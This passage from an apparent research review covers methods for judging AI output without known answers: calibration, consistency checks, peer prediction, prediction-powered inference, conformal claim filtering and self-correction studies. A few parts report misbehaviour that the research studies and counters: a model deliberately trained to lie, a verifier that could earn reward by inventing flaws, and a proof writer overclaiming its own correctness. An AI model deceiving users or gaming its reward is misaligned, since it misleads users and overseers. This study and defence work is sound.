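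Transfer fails in this way because confidence usually changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true probabilities from US life tables and could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, the models tended to be underconfident. This mismatch between confidence and difficulty was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, so newer systems may transfer better.

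Uncheckable questions are often harder than checkable ones, either because experts have failed to answer them or because the model's training text can't have contained the facts. A calibration correction fitted on textbook questions is therefore likely to leave a model overconfident on open ones.

Some methods try to detect the drop in accuracy from the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that, on labelled data, the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right 80% of the time, 80% of the labelled cases lie above the threshold. If only 65% of new, unlabelled cases lie above it, they estimate an accuracy of 65%. Across several image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method depends on confidence falling along with accuracy, so it would miss the drop if the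 model were equally confident on hard and easy cases.

Conformal methods, which set an error limit with a statistical guarantee, also need the labelled cases to resemble the new ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a rule that lets a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set on easy questions. The rule appeared perfectly safe when the researchers defined "hard" questions as those on which the model had low confidence, because the model declined all of them. But when they used a different model's scores to define difficulty, the error measure rose to 0.233, well above the target. Testing whether a threshold set on easy questions also works on hard ones therefore requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model being tested.

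Researchers can test whether a calibration correction extends to harder questions by fitting it on the easier checkable questions and trying it on the harder checkable ones. If it works, they have some reason to expect it to hold for slightly harder questions, but not for questions of a different kind. Tests on simulated cases with known answers have the same limitation, since real data may not resemble the simulation.

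### A calibrated reference model

A second model can supply the missing information if it is known to be calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker but calibrated reference model to correct a stronger, miscalibrated one. In the paper's example, both models forecast whether an investment will double in value. The strong model assigns a probability of 10% to half of the cases (group A) and 70% to the rest (group B), an average of 40%. The reference assigns 50% to every case. If the reference is calibrated, the strong model's average should also be 50%, so its forecasts must be wrong for at least one group.

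Kong, Wang and colleagues also describe the contradiction as a chance to make money. Each forecast can be read as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the investment doubles. A trader who buys at the strong model's prices and sells at the reference's price gains 0.40 on each ticket in group A and loses 0.20 on each in group B. The average profit is 0.10 per ticket, however the investments turn out.

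Let $a$ and $b$ be the true shares that double in groups A and B. A calibrated reference means that $a + b = 1$, but it doesn't show how the successes divide between the groups. The method moves the strong model's forecasts to the nearest pair that satisfies this condition, a step called projection. Here it adds 10 points to each, giving 20% and 80%. The expected Brier score falls by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.1-a)^2 - (0.2-a)^2 + (0.7-b)^2 - (0.8-b)^2\right] = 0.1(a+b) - 0.09 = 0.01.$$

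The result depends only on the sum $a+b$, so the improvement is the same for every truth that is consistent with the reference.

| True shares in A and B | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

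The correction is guaranteed to improve the Brier score, but not to produce calibrated forecasts. In the last row, the corrected forecasts are still almost the reverse of the truth.

The general theorem rests on a property called mutual calibration. Two models are mutually calibrated if at least one possible pattern of outcomes would make both of them calibrated. Kong, Wang and colleagues prove that there is a correction that never worsens the expected score, and improves it for at least one possible truth, if and only if the two models are not mutually calibrated. This holds for the Brier score and other strictly proper scoring rules. The guaranteed gain equals the distance the projection moves the forecasts, measured in a way that matches the score.

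The "only if" half means that such a method can guarantee an improvement only when the two models cannot both be calibrated. If the strong model had said 30% and 70%, its average would have matched the reference's 50%, and both models could have been calibrated. No correction based on their forecasts alone could then be guaranteed to help, even if the true shares were 50% in both groups.

The gain also depends on the reference being accurate. If the true overall share in the example is 45% instead of 50%, then $a+b = 0.9$ and the gain disappears. If it is 40%, the correction makes the Brier score worse by 0.01. Kong, Wang and colleagues prove a more general version in which the guarantee shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows.

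Their experiments used three families of models with about 8 billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3) and three sets of multiple-choice questions. In each family, the post-trained model was the strong model and its base model was the reference, because post-training often makes a model more accurate but worse calibrated. They fitted the correction without using any answers and tested it on separate questions. On the two main question sets, the ECE of the post-trained models fell by 47% to 87%, with almost no change in accuracy. As a control, they replaced the base model with a dummy reference that gave every option the same probability. The reductions were much smaller, so the base models were contributing real information.

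The researchers could confirm that the base models were usually better calibrated because these questions had known answers. Where such evidence is missing, they suggest testing candidate references on a small labelled set. This again relies on the assumption of transfer, that the reference is as well calibrated on the uncheckable questions as on the labelled ones. The amount of computation also grows with the number of possible answers, and they warn that it may be infeasible for open-ended text.

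Two other methods use the base model without offering a worst-case guarantee. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the post-trained model's temperature until its probabilities match the base model's, using only questions where the two models agree. When they disagree, the base model's confidence refers to its own answer, which is less likely to be correct, so matching it would make the post-trained model underconfident. With Gemma-3-12B as the base model, this method reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070, although the two models come from different developers. In experiments by Kong, Wang and colleagues, it also beat their own method on Llama, with an ECE of 0.045 against 0.134 on one question set.

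*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence in free-form answers by feeding the post-trained model's answer into the base model and averaging the probabilities that the base model gives to its tokens. The ECE was 42.9% lower on average than with the best earlier methods that need no labels. On TriviaQA it fell to between 0.03 and 0.11, but on Natural Questions and SQuAD it remained between 0.21 and 0.32, while temperature scaling with labelled answers achieved 0.05 to 0.13. Base models are evidently not a reliable reference for every kind of question. The two models also learned from much of the same text, so both can assign high confidence to a mistake that the text repeats often.

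### Coherence between related claims

Probabilities for related claims must be consistent with each other, whether or not the claims are true. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 100%. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, and an event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2035. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses such relations to test models on questions that people can't answer. If a model's answers violate one of these relations, at least one answer must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

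Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a compound lowers blood pressure and, when asked separately, a 45% probability that it doesn't. These should total 100% but total 115%, so at least one is off by 7.5 points or more. Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 62.5% and 37.5%, which lowers the combined squared error by 0.011 whether or not the compound works. The reasoning is the same as for the reference model, except that the rules of probability replace the reference.

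Small violations are normal, because a model's answers vary with wording and random sampling. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) therefore treats each forecast as a true probability plus random error and asks whether a violation is too large to be noise. It assumes that the error has variance $\sigma^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability, so forecasts near 0 or 100% should vary less than those near 50%. For a claim with forecast $p_1$ and its negation with forecast $p_2$, this means comparing $|p_1 + p_2 - 1|$ with

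$$\sigma\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where the forecasts stand in for the unknown true probabilities. A total of 98% counts about three and a half times as heavily against forecasts of 1% and 97% as against forecasts of 50% and 48%.

Passing such checks is weak evidence of calibration, because they test only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. A model that gives 80% to a hundred false claims and 20% to their negations passes the negation check every time. Scientific errors are often consistent in this way. If a model uses the wrong half-life to date a set of rock samples, every date will be wrong, but the dates will still put the samples in a consistent order of age, and the probabilities based on them can be coherent. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question also passes the negation check, though its answers don't help the user distinguish true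 claims from false ones.

Consistency checks are therefore best for finding faults. They need few resources and no known answers, and a large violation shows that some of a model's probabilities can't be trusted. Correcting the violations makes the probabilities consistent with each other, but they may still be far from the truth.

### Agreement among models

Another option is to ask several models and compare their answers. Rewarding agreement alone encourages each model to give whichever answer is most popular. Peer prediction, a family of methods from economics, scores the models' reports against each other so that honest reporting is each model's best strategy if the others are honest too.

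*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes one version, called correlated agreement, which takes the rate at which two reviewers agree on the same question and subtracts the rate at which their answers to unrelated questions match. Suppose that half of a set of claims are valid and that two reviewers each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. They agree on the same claim 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), and their answers on two unrelated claims match 50% of the time, so the score is 0.18. If one reviewer calls everything valid, both rates are 50% and the score is 0. If one reviewer reports the opposite of every honest judgement, the score is −0.18.

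This fails if the reviewers share their errors. Suppose both are language models that call a claim valid whenever it is fluently written, and fluency is unrelated to validity. They always agree when they judge the same claim. If half of the claims are fluent, they agree half of the time when they judge unrelated claims. Their score is 0.50, nearly three times that of the competent reviewers, although they are right only half of the time.

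The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, also asks each respondent to predict how the others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 40% of respondents say that a reaction needs a catalyst, but the typical prediction was 25%, that answer scores $\ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$. The majority answer, given by 60% when the prediction was 75%, scores −0.22. The idea is that people with uncommon knowledge often know that it is uncommon, so a minority can be right and receive credit for it. But if every model gives the same wrong answer and predicts that the others will too, the score is $\ln(1/1) = 0$, which does not reveal the error. If 90% give the wrong answer when the prediction was 80%, that answer gets a positive score.

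Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to free-form answers from language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The second model earns

$$\log \Pr(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{target's answer}),$$

so an answer that doubles the estimated probability earns $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. They prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by departing from them alone, and that no other equilibrium pays more on average. The proof requires all the models to start from the same prior probabilities. A second theorem relaxes this for large and varied groups, but neither covers models that collude.

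In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to give deceptive answers and then retrained using peer prediction scores. It regained most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters and no correct answers were used. This is good evidence that the method can discourage lying when the models are capable of answering, but it doesn't address honest mistakes. Under the theorem, a model is rewarded for reporting its own answer, so if the models learned the same falsehood, their honest reports will repeat it. The scores also rank answers against each other without giving the probability that any of them is correct.

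On questions with known answers, agreement can be informative. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 AI agents rate each other's answers and compared the ratings with the agents' accuracy. The correlation was 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, the agents' self-ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.54. These figures show that peers can rank agents from better to worse, which is easier than judging a single claim. The researchers caution that the agents may have seen the benchmarks before, and that the result doesn't validate peer ratings on open-ended tasks.

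The benefit of using several models therefore depends on how independent their errors are. Ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent models, by the formula for correlated results in the previous section. Researchers can estimate the correlation by counting how often the models give the same wrong answer, but only on questions with known answers.

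## Statistical methods: correcting AI-generated data with a checked sample

A scientist who checks a sample of a model's output can use it to correct a conclusion about the whole set and give that conclusion an error margin. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 online comments as toxic or not, and people label a few hundred of the same comments. The scientist can use the human labels to correct the model's estimate of the share of toxic comments, without knowing which of the unchecked labels are wrong.

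### Why accurate labels can give a wrong conclusion

Labelling errors do the most damage when they are related to the quantity under study. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug-safety study of 10,000 patients in which an annotator reads each health record and notes whether the patient had an adverse event. The drug's true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

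| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 15% of all records wrong at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator produces the estimate closest to the true value. The second annotator's labels make the drug look safer than it is, because most of the errors are missed events among the treated patients.

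Yue and Vance (2026) show in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that a labeller with the same error rates in every group multiplies any difference between groups by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. A labeller that catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would turn a 10-point difference into 7 points. If the error rates differ between groups, the labels can show a difference where none exists.

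Yue and Vance found that a model's labelling errors reversed a trend in 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already labelled. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you", but 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so by Haiku's labels toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while by the crowd's labels it fell by 0.12 points. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments, two thirds of the false rise disappeared.

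Good overall agreement with people would not have ruled this out. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller could have a kappa of 0.9, flag as many of these comments as the crowd did, and still report any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

Agreement among models does not rule out error either. Yang and Wang had eight models rescore pupils' essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. All eight sets of scores gave a positive effect, between 0.19 and 0.35, but the human scores had given 0.44. Yang and Wang also re-analysed a study of whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. Using two of the eight models reversed the original finding.

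### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the conclusion by estimating the model's average error. Let $f_i$ be the AI's label for item $i$ and $Y_i$ the true label, each 1 or 0. Since $Y_i = f_i - (f_i - Y_i)$, the average true label is the average AI label minus the average error. The AI labels on all $N$ items supply the first average, and the $n$ checked items supply an estimate of the second:

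$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(f_j - Y_j).$$

The model doesn't have to be accurate, and its errors don't have to be random. The checked items only have to be a random sample, so that their average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error overall. The 95% confidence interval combines the uncertainty of the two averages:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

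where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the errors and $\sigma^2_f$ that of the AI labels.

In an invented example, an AI labels 10,000 items and calls 30% of them positive. People check 400 at random and find that 6% are false positives and 2% are false negatives. A false positive counts as an error of +1 and a false negative as −1, so the average error is 0.04 and the corrected estimate is 26%. The variance of the errors is $0.08 - 0.04^2 = 0.0784$, which gives a margin of

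$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0784}{400} + \frac{0.21}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.029.$$

| Data used | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| 400 checks alone | 26% | ±4.3 points |
| AI labels corrected with the checks | 26% | ±2.9 points |

The AI is right on 92% of the items, yet the interval computed from its labels alone runs from 29.1% to 30.9% and misses the corrected estimate by more than three points. Having the AI label a million more items would narrow that interval without moving it towards the truth. The AI labels are still useful, because without them the scientist would need nearly 890 checks to reach a margin of 2.9 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the checks, so even unlimited AI labels would only reduce the margin to 2.7 points.

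Inaccurate AI labels can make the corrected interval wider than the one from the checks alone. If 15% of the items were false positives and another 15% false negatives, the corrected margin would be 5.4 points, compared with 4.5 from the checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the AI labels by a factor $\lambda$ chosen from the data. A factor of 0 gives the estimate from the checks alone, and a factor of 1 gives the original method. With the best $\lambda$, about 0.27, the margin in this case falls to 4.3 points. In the first example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.74, and the margin falls from 2.9 to 2.6 points.

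The same approach works for medians and regression coefficients, and Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to older methods in survey sampling. But it fails if the checked items don't represent the rest, for instance if people checked last year's comments but the study concerns this year's. The predictions must also be independent of the checked data, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. A scientist who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that best matches the 400 checked labels will underestimate that prompt's error on the other items.

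### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a related method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), for social scientists who want to use AI labels in a regression. DSL replaces each label with a corrected value and runs the regression on those values. In its simplest form, the corrected value is

$$\tilde Y_i = f_i - \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(f_i - Y_i),$$

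where $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked the item and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the item would be chosen for checking.

In the example, each item had a 4% chance of being checked, so each error found stands for 25 errors in the full set. A checked false positive gets the value $1 - 25 = -24$, and a checked false negative gets 25. All other items keep their AI label. These values make no sense for individual items, but their average is 26%, as before. If the errors are concentrated in one group, the corrections will be too, and the regression takes them into account.

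The scientist can give some items, such as those from a small group, a higher chance of being checked, as long as every item has a known chance above zero. In tests on 18 labelling tasks, DSL had low bias and its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should. The method treats the human labels as correct, so it can't remove the labellers' errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for such corrections, including an R package for DSL.

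A simpler correction estimates the labeller's true-positive and false-positive rates and divides the observed difference by the gap between them. It assumes these rates are the same everywhere. When Yue and Vance applied a standard correction for error rates to Haiku's labels, the false trend more than doubled, to +2.02 points per level.

Even sound methods can fail with small samples. Yue and Vance ran simulated audits on collections in which every comment had a human label, so they could check whether each 95% interval contained the right answer. In the worst cases, PPI++ intervals contained it only 55% of the time and DSL intervals 79%. Some of the statistics depended heavily on a few comments in short threads, which a small random sample seldom includes. Their method, Threadsafe, has people check more of the comments that most affect the result and adjusts for the unequal chances of selection.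 Its intervals kept their intended coverage with as few as 250 human labels, and 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

### How often uncorrected labels mislead

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion by treating a model's labels as the truth. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and formed 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Eighteen models, each with several prompts per task, produced 13 million labels. For every hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed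 none where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for labels assigned at random. It is the average of two rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference and one for hypotheses where they did. OpenAI's GPT-4o reported a false difference in 26% of the first group. In the second group, it missed the difference in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%, so its overall error rate was 31%.

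Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for cases where the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intends it. Deliberate abuse would be easy, because for 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Better labelling reduced the risk, but one task with an F1 score of 0.93 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) still gave wrong conclusions half of the time.

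Some of these errors are small changes that push a result across the usual significance threshold of $p = 0.05$, and error rates near that threshold approached 70%. The models are also from the GPT-4o generation, but newer models can still get a conclusion wrong. In samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, Haiku 5.5 and the crowd disagreed on whether toxicity rises, falls or does neither with reply depth in 70% to 100% of cases. This is one research question with a known bias, so it doesn't give a general error rate for current models.

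Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. When they mixed human and model labels without a correction, they found false differences in 30% to 38% of cases, although the test should allow only 5%. DSL reduced this rate substantially, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, reduced it to about 5% with only 100 human labels. However, the corrected analyses missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Much of this loss is unavoidable, because uncorrected analyses detect small differences by treating estimates as more precise than they are. In the invented example, a two-point change from a known earlier rate would seem established with the uncorrected margin of 0.9 points, but not with the correct margin of 2.9.

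More surprisingly, 1,000 human labels used alone had the lowest overall error rate, about 20%, although adding good AI labels should in theory reduce it. This may be because the models labelled some tasks very badly, with F1 scores of about 0.2, and a correction method has to estimate from a small sample how much weight to give their labels. Before labelling a large collection, a scientist can check on a pilot sample whether the model is accurate enough to be worth including.

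### Removing doubtful claims from generated text

Correcting an average doesn't help someone who has to use a particular generated answer. Conformal methods can make individual answers more reliable by deleting doubtful claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) used this approach with GPT-4 in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

1. The model answers a question, and a second prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
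2. Each claim receives a confidence score. The best-performing score was the number of times the claim reappeared in five more answers to the same question.
3. For each labelled example, the researchers find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
4. They choose a cut-off high enough for the required share of the examples and apply it to new answers.

With 50 labelled examples and a target of 80%, the method ranks the 50 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 41st. If a new question comes from the same source, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall at any of the 51 possible positions in the ranking, so the chance that the 41st is high enough is at least 41/51, or just over 80%. The proof works with any confidence score, but with a poor score the method will delete many true claims along with the false ones. With 50 examples the method can't guarantee more than about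 98%, and a 99% target requires at least 99 examples.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%. For mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the claims raised this share by about 15 percentage points. An empty answer counts as correct, so assessing the guarantee also requires knowing how much text remains.

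The guarantee holds on average over similar questions and over possible sets of labelled examples. In tests with about 25 examples for setting the cut-off, the actual share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a user aiming for 80% could easily get a cut-off that yields 71%. The average can also hide large differences between topics. For example, an 80% target is met if three quarters of the questions are about famous people, with 90% of answers correct, and the rest are about obscure people, with only 50% correct. The method therefore doesn't show that any particular claim has an 80% probability of being correct.

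The guarantee also does not carry over to a new field or a different model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set the cut-off using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to claims from another source. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Even changing the same model's settings can matter. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models after changing their temperature (the randomness of their output) or their quantization (the rounding of their internal numbers to save memory). Tests that kept the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the models would be in use.

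### Synthetic data

The methods so far compare AI output with the truth for the same items. With fully synthetic patients, researchers can only compare whole datasets. They may test whether each variable has a realistic distribution, whether pairs of variables are related as they should be, or whether the data obey known physical laws. Passing such a test shows only that the synthetic data reproduce the properties tested.

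An invented example shows what comparing pairs can miss. Half of the patients take a drug and half smoke, and smoking is equally common among those who take the drug and those who don't. The table gives the share who develop a complication.

| Patients | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers without the drug | 10% | 5% |
| Smokers without the drug | 10% | 15% |
| Non-smokers with the drug | 10% | 15% |
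| Smokers with the drug | 30% | 25% |

In both datasets, the rate is 20% with the drug and 10% without it, and 20% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers. Every comparison of two variables matches. But in the real data the drug harms only smokers, while in the synthetic data it adds 10 points to everyone's risk. A scientist studying the synthetic patients would learn the assumption about the drug built into the generator, and generating a million more patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

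In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) asked a language model to write scripts that generate readings from a short circuit containing diodes, then built the circuit and compared the generated readings with real measurements. The generated voltage, current and resistance satisfied Ohm's law to within about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, compared with $6 \times 10^{-3}$ ohms for the real readings. Real instruments add separate noise to each measurement, so a fit this close suggests that the script calculated one quantity from the others. Even when the model received the full experimental procedure, all its data fell below 0.3 volts and missed the range in which the diodes change the circuit's behaviour.

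Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't generate valid data beyond what their training covers, but a test on one circuit is far too little evidence for that. The test does show the value of checking synthetic data against physical laws as well as typical statistics. A better script could add realistic noise and pass the first check, but its output would still contain no new information about how the circuit behaves.

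### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists use language models in place of people, giving the model a description of a participant and asking how that person would respond. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers validate these simulations. Researchers commonly test whether simulated experiments reproduce known effects at the right size, how well the simulation predicts a particular person's answers, and whether judges can tell simulated responses from human ones.

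One comparison of effects covers 156 studies. Depending on the model, simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If one model had both of these rates, a significant simulated effect would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and provide no evidence that the effect was real.

Predictions for individuals can look better. One study used long interviews to simulate 1,000 people, and the simulations matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is good evidence for those participants and questions, but it doesn't show that the simulations would respond correctly to a new experiment. Hullman and colleagues also warn that a model may do well on published studies because it has memorised them.

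They recommend using simulations on their own only for exploration, such as finding confusing questions or choosing which hypotheses to test on people. To confirm a hypothesis, researchers can combine simulated responses with a human sample and correct for the difference between them, as in prediction-powered inference. The gain depends on how well the simulation predicts individual responses. If simulated responses are unlimited and have a correlation of $r$ with the human ones, the best correction makes an estimate from $n$ people about as precise as one from $n/(1-r^2)$ people without simulation. At a correlation of 0.8, 1,000 people give the precision of about 2,800, but at 0.3 they give the precision of only about 1,100.

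The correction requires human answers to the question under study, from the population under study. Researchers have also proposed simulating hard-to-reach groups and people from the past. If no human answers exist, the simulation cannot be corrected.

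## Experiments: how well models check their own answers

Without a checked sample, a scientist can still ask the model to check its own answer. Researchers test how well this works by using questions whose answers they know but don't show the model.

In the standard experiment, a model answers a question, reviews its answer without outside information and then answers again. Researchers compare its accuracy before and after the review. In one control, an outside source accurately tells the model whether each answer is right, which shows how much a perfect checker would help. In another, a different model checks the answers. A fair comparison also requires a test in which the model gets the same number of attempts without review, because extra attempts alone can raise accuracy.

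### Early results

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). Each model could revise its answer twice. In the control, the researchers stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was correct.

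| Model and test | First answer | After two self-reviews | With correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Self-review lowered accuracy in every row. The GPT-4 samples were small (200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA), but accuracy also fell for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2.

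Correct verdicts can raise a model's accuracy even if its reasoning doesn't improve. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and a model that learns its answer is wrong can rule one out. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining options, two more attempts would have raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

To be useful, a review must repair more answers than it spoils. Suppose that a model starts with accuracy $p$, and that the review turns a share $a$ of its correct answers into wrong ones and a share $b$ of its wrong answers into correct ones. Its accuracy changes by

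$$(1-p)\,b - p\,a.$$

At GPT-4's 95.5% accuracy on GSM8K, this is positive only if $b$ is more than 21 times $a$. At GPT-3.5's 75.9%, $b$ has to be more than about three times $a$. A strong model therefore gains little from reviewing every answer unless it almost never changes a correct one.

Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier successes of self-correction came from poor initial instructions. In one study of a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first request, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

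Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, gave GPT-4 problems whose solutions a simple program can check with certainty. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that no two connected points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange a set of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. The study used 100 problems of each kind and allowed up to 15 rounds of checking.

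| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks each revision | Program checks 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

In the fourth column, the program reported only whether GPT-4's answer was right. Explaining the first error raised accuracy to 87% in Blocksworld but made almost no difference in the other tasks. In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same question again, yet it did about as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from using a reliable program to select the correct attempts.

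GPT-4 was a poor checker of graph colourings because it rejected nearly everything. In a separate test of its verdicts, it accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings (4.2%) and 25 of 382 incorrect ones (6.5%). It was therefore slightly less likely to accept a correct colouring than an incorrect one, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.65. In Blocksworld, where self-checking did help, it accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of incorrect ones, a ratio of 4.6.

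### When checking is easier than answering

Finding a valid colouring of a graph can take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Many researchers expected self-checking to work because of this difference. GPT-4 didn't benefit because it couldn't check colourings reliably, and its critiques often included connections that weren't in the graph.

For some questions, such as someone's birthday, checking an answer is no easier than producing it, because the model needs the same fact for both. Self-checking is more promising when a short calculation or a counterexample can refute a claim.

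Confirming an alleged error is also usually easier than finding one, since the checker knows where to look. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to find flaws in its own proofs.

### What reasoning training has changed

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This doesn't necessarily teach a model to check an argument, because a flawed argument can lead to the right answer. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek report that models trained this way often call invalid proofs valid, even when the flaws are obvious.

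1. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier model learned to predict these scores and describe the flaws.
2. The verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws. Experts therefore graded its critiques, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from their grades to judge whether the alleged flaws were real. Adding its judgements to the verifier's training raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.
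3. The proof-writing model learned to follow each proof with an assessment of it, and received a reward for both.

Before the third stage, the proof writer tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. For correctly formatted output, the new reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its written assessment. A writer with a fatally flawed proof earns nothing by claiming that it is perfect, but up to 0.24 by describing the flaws accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the writer does best if it repairs the flaws before it finishes.

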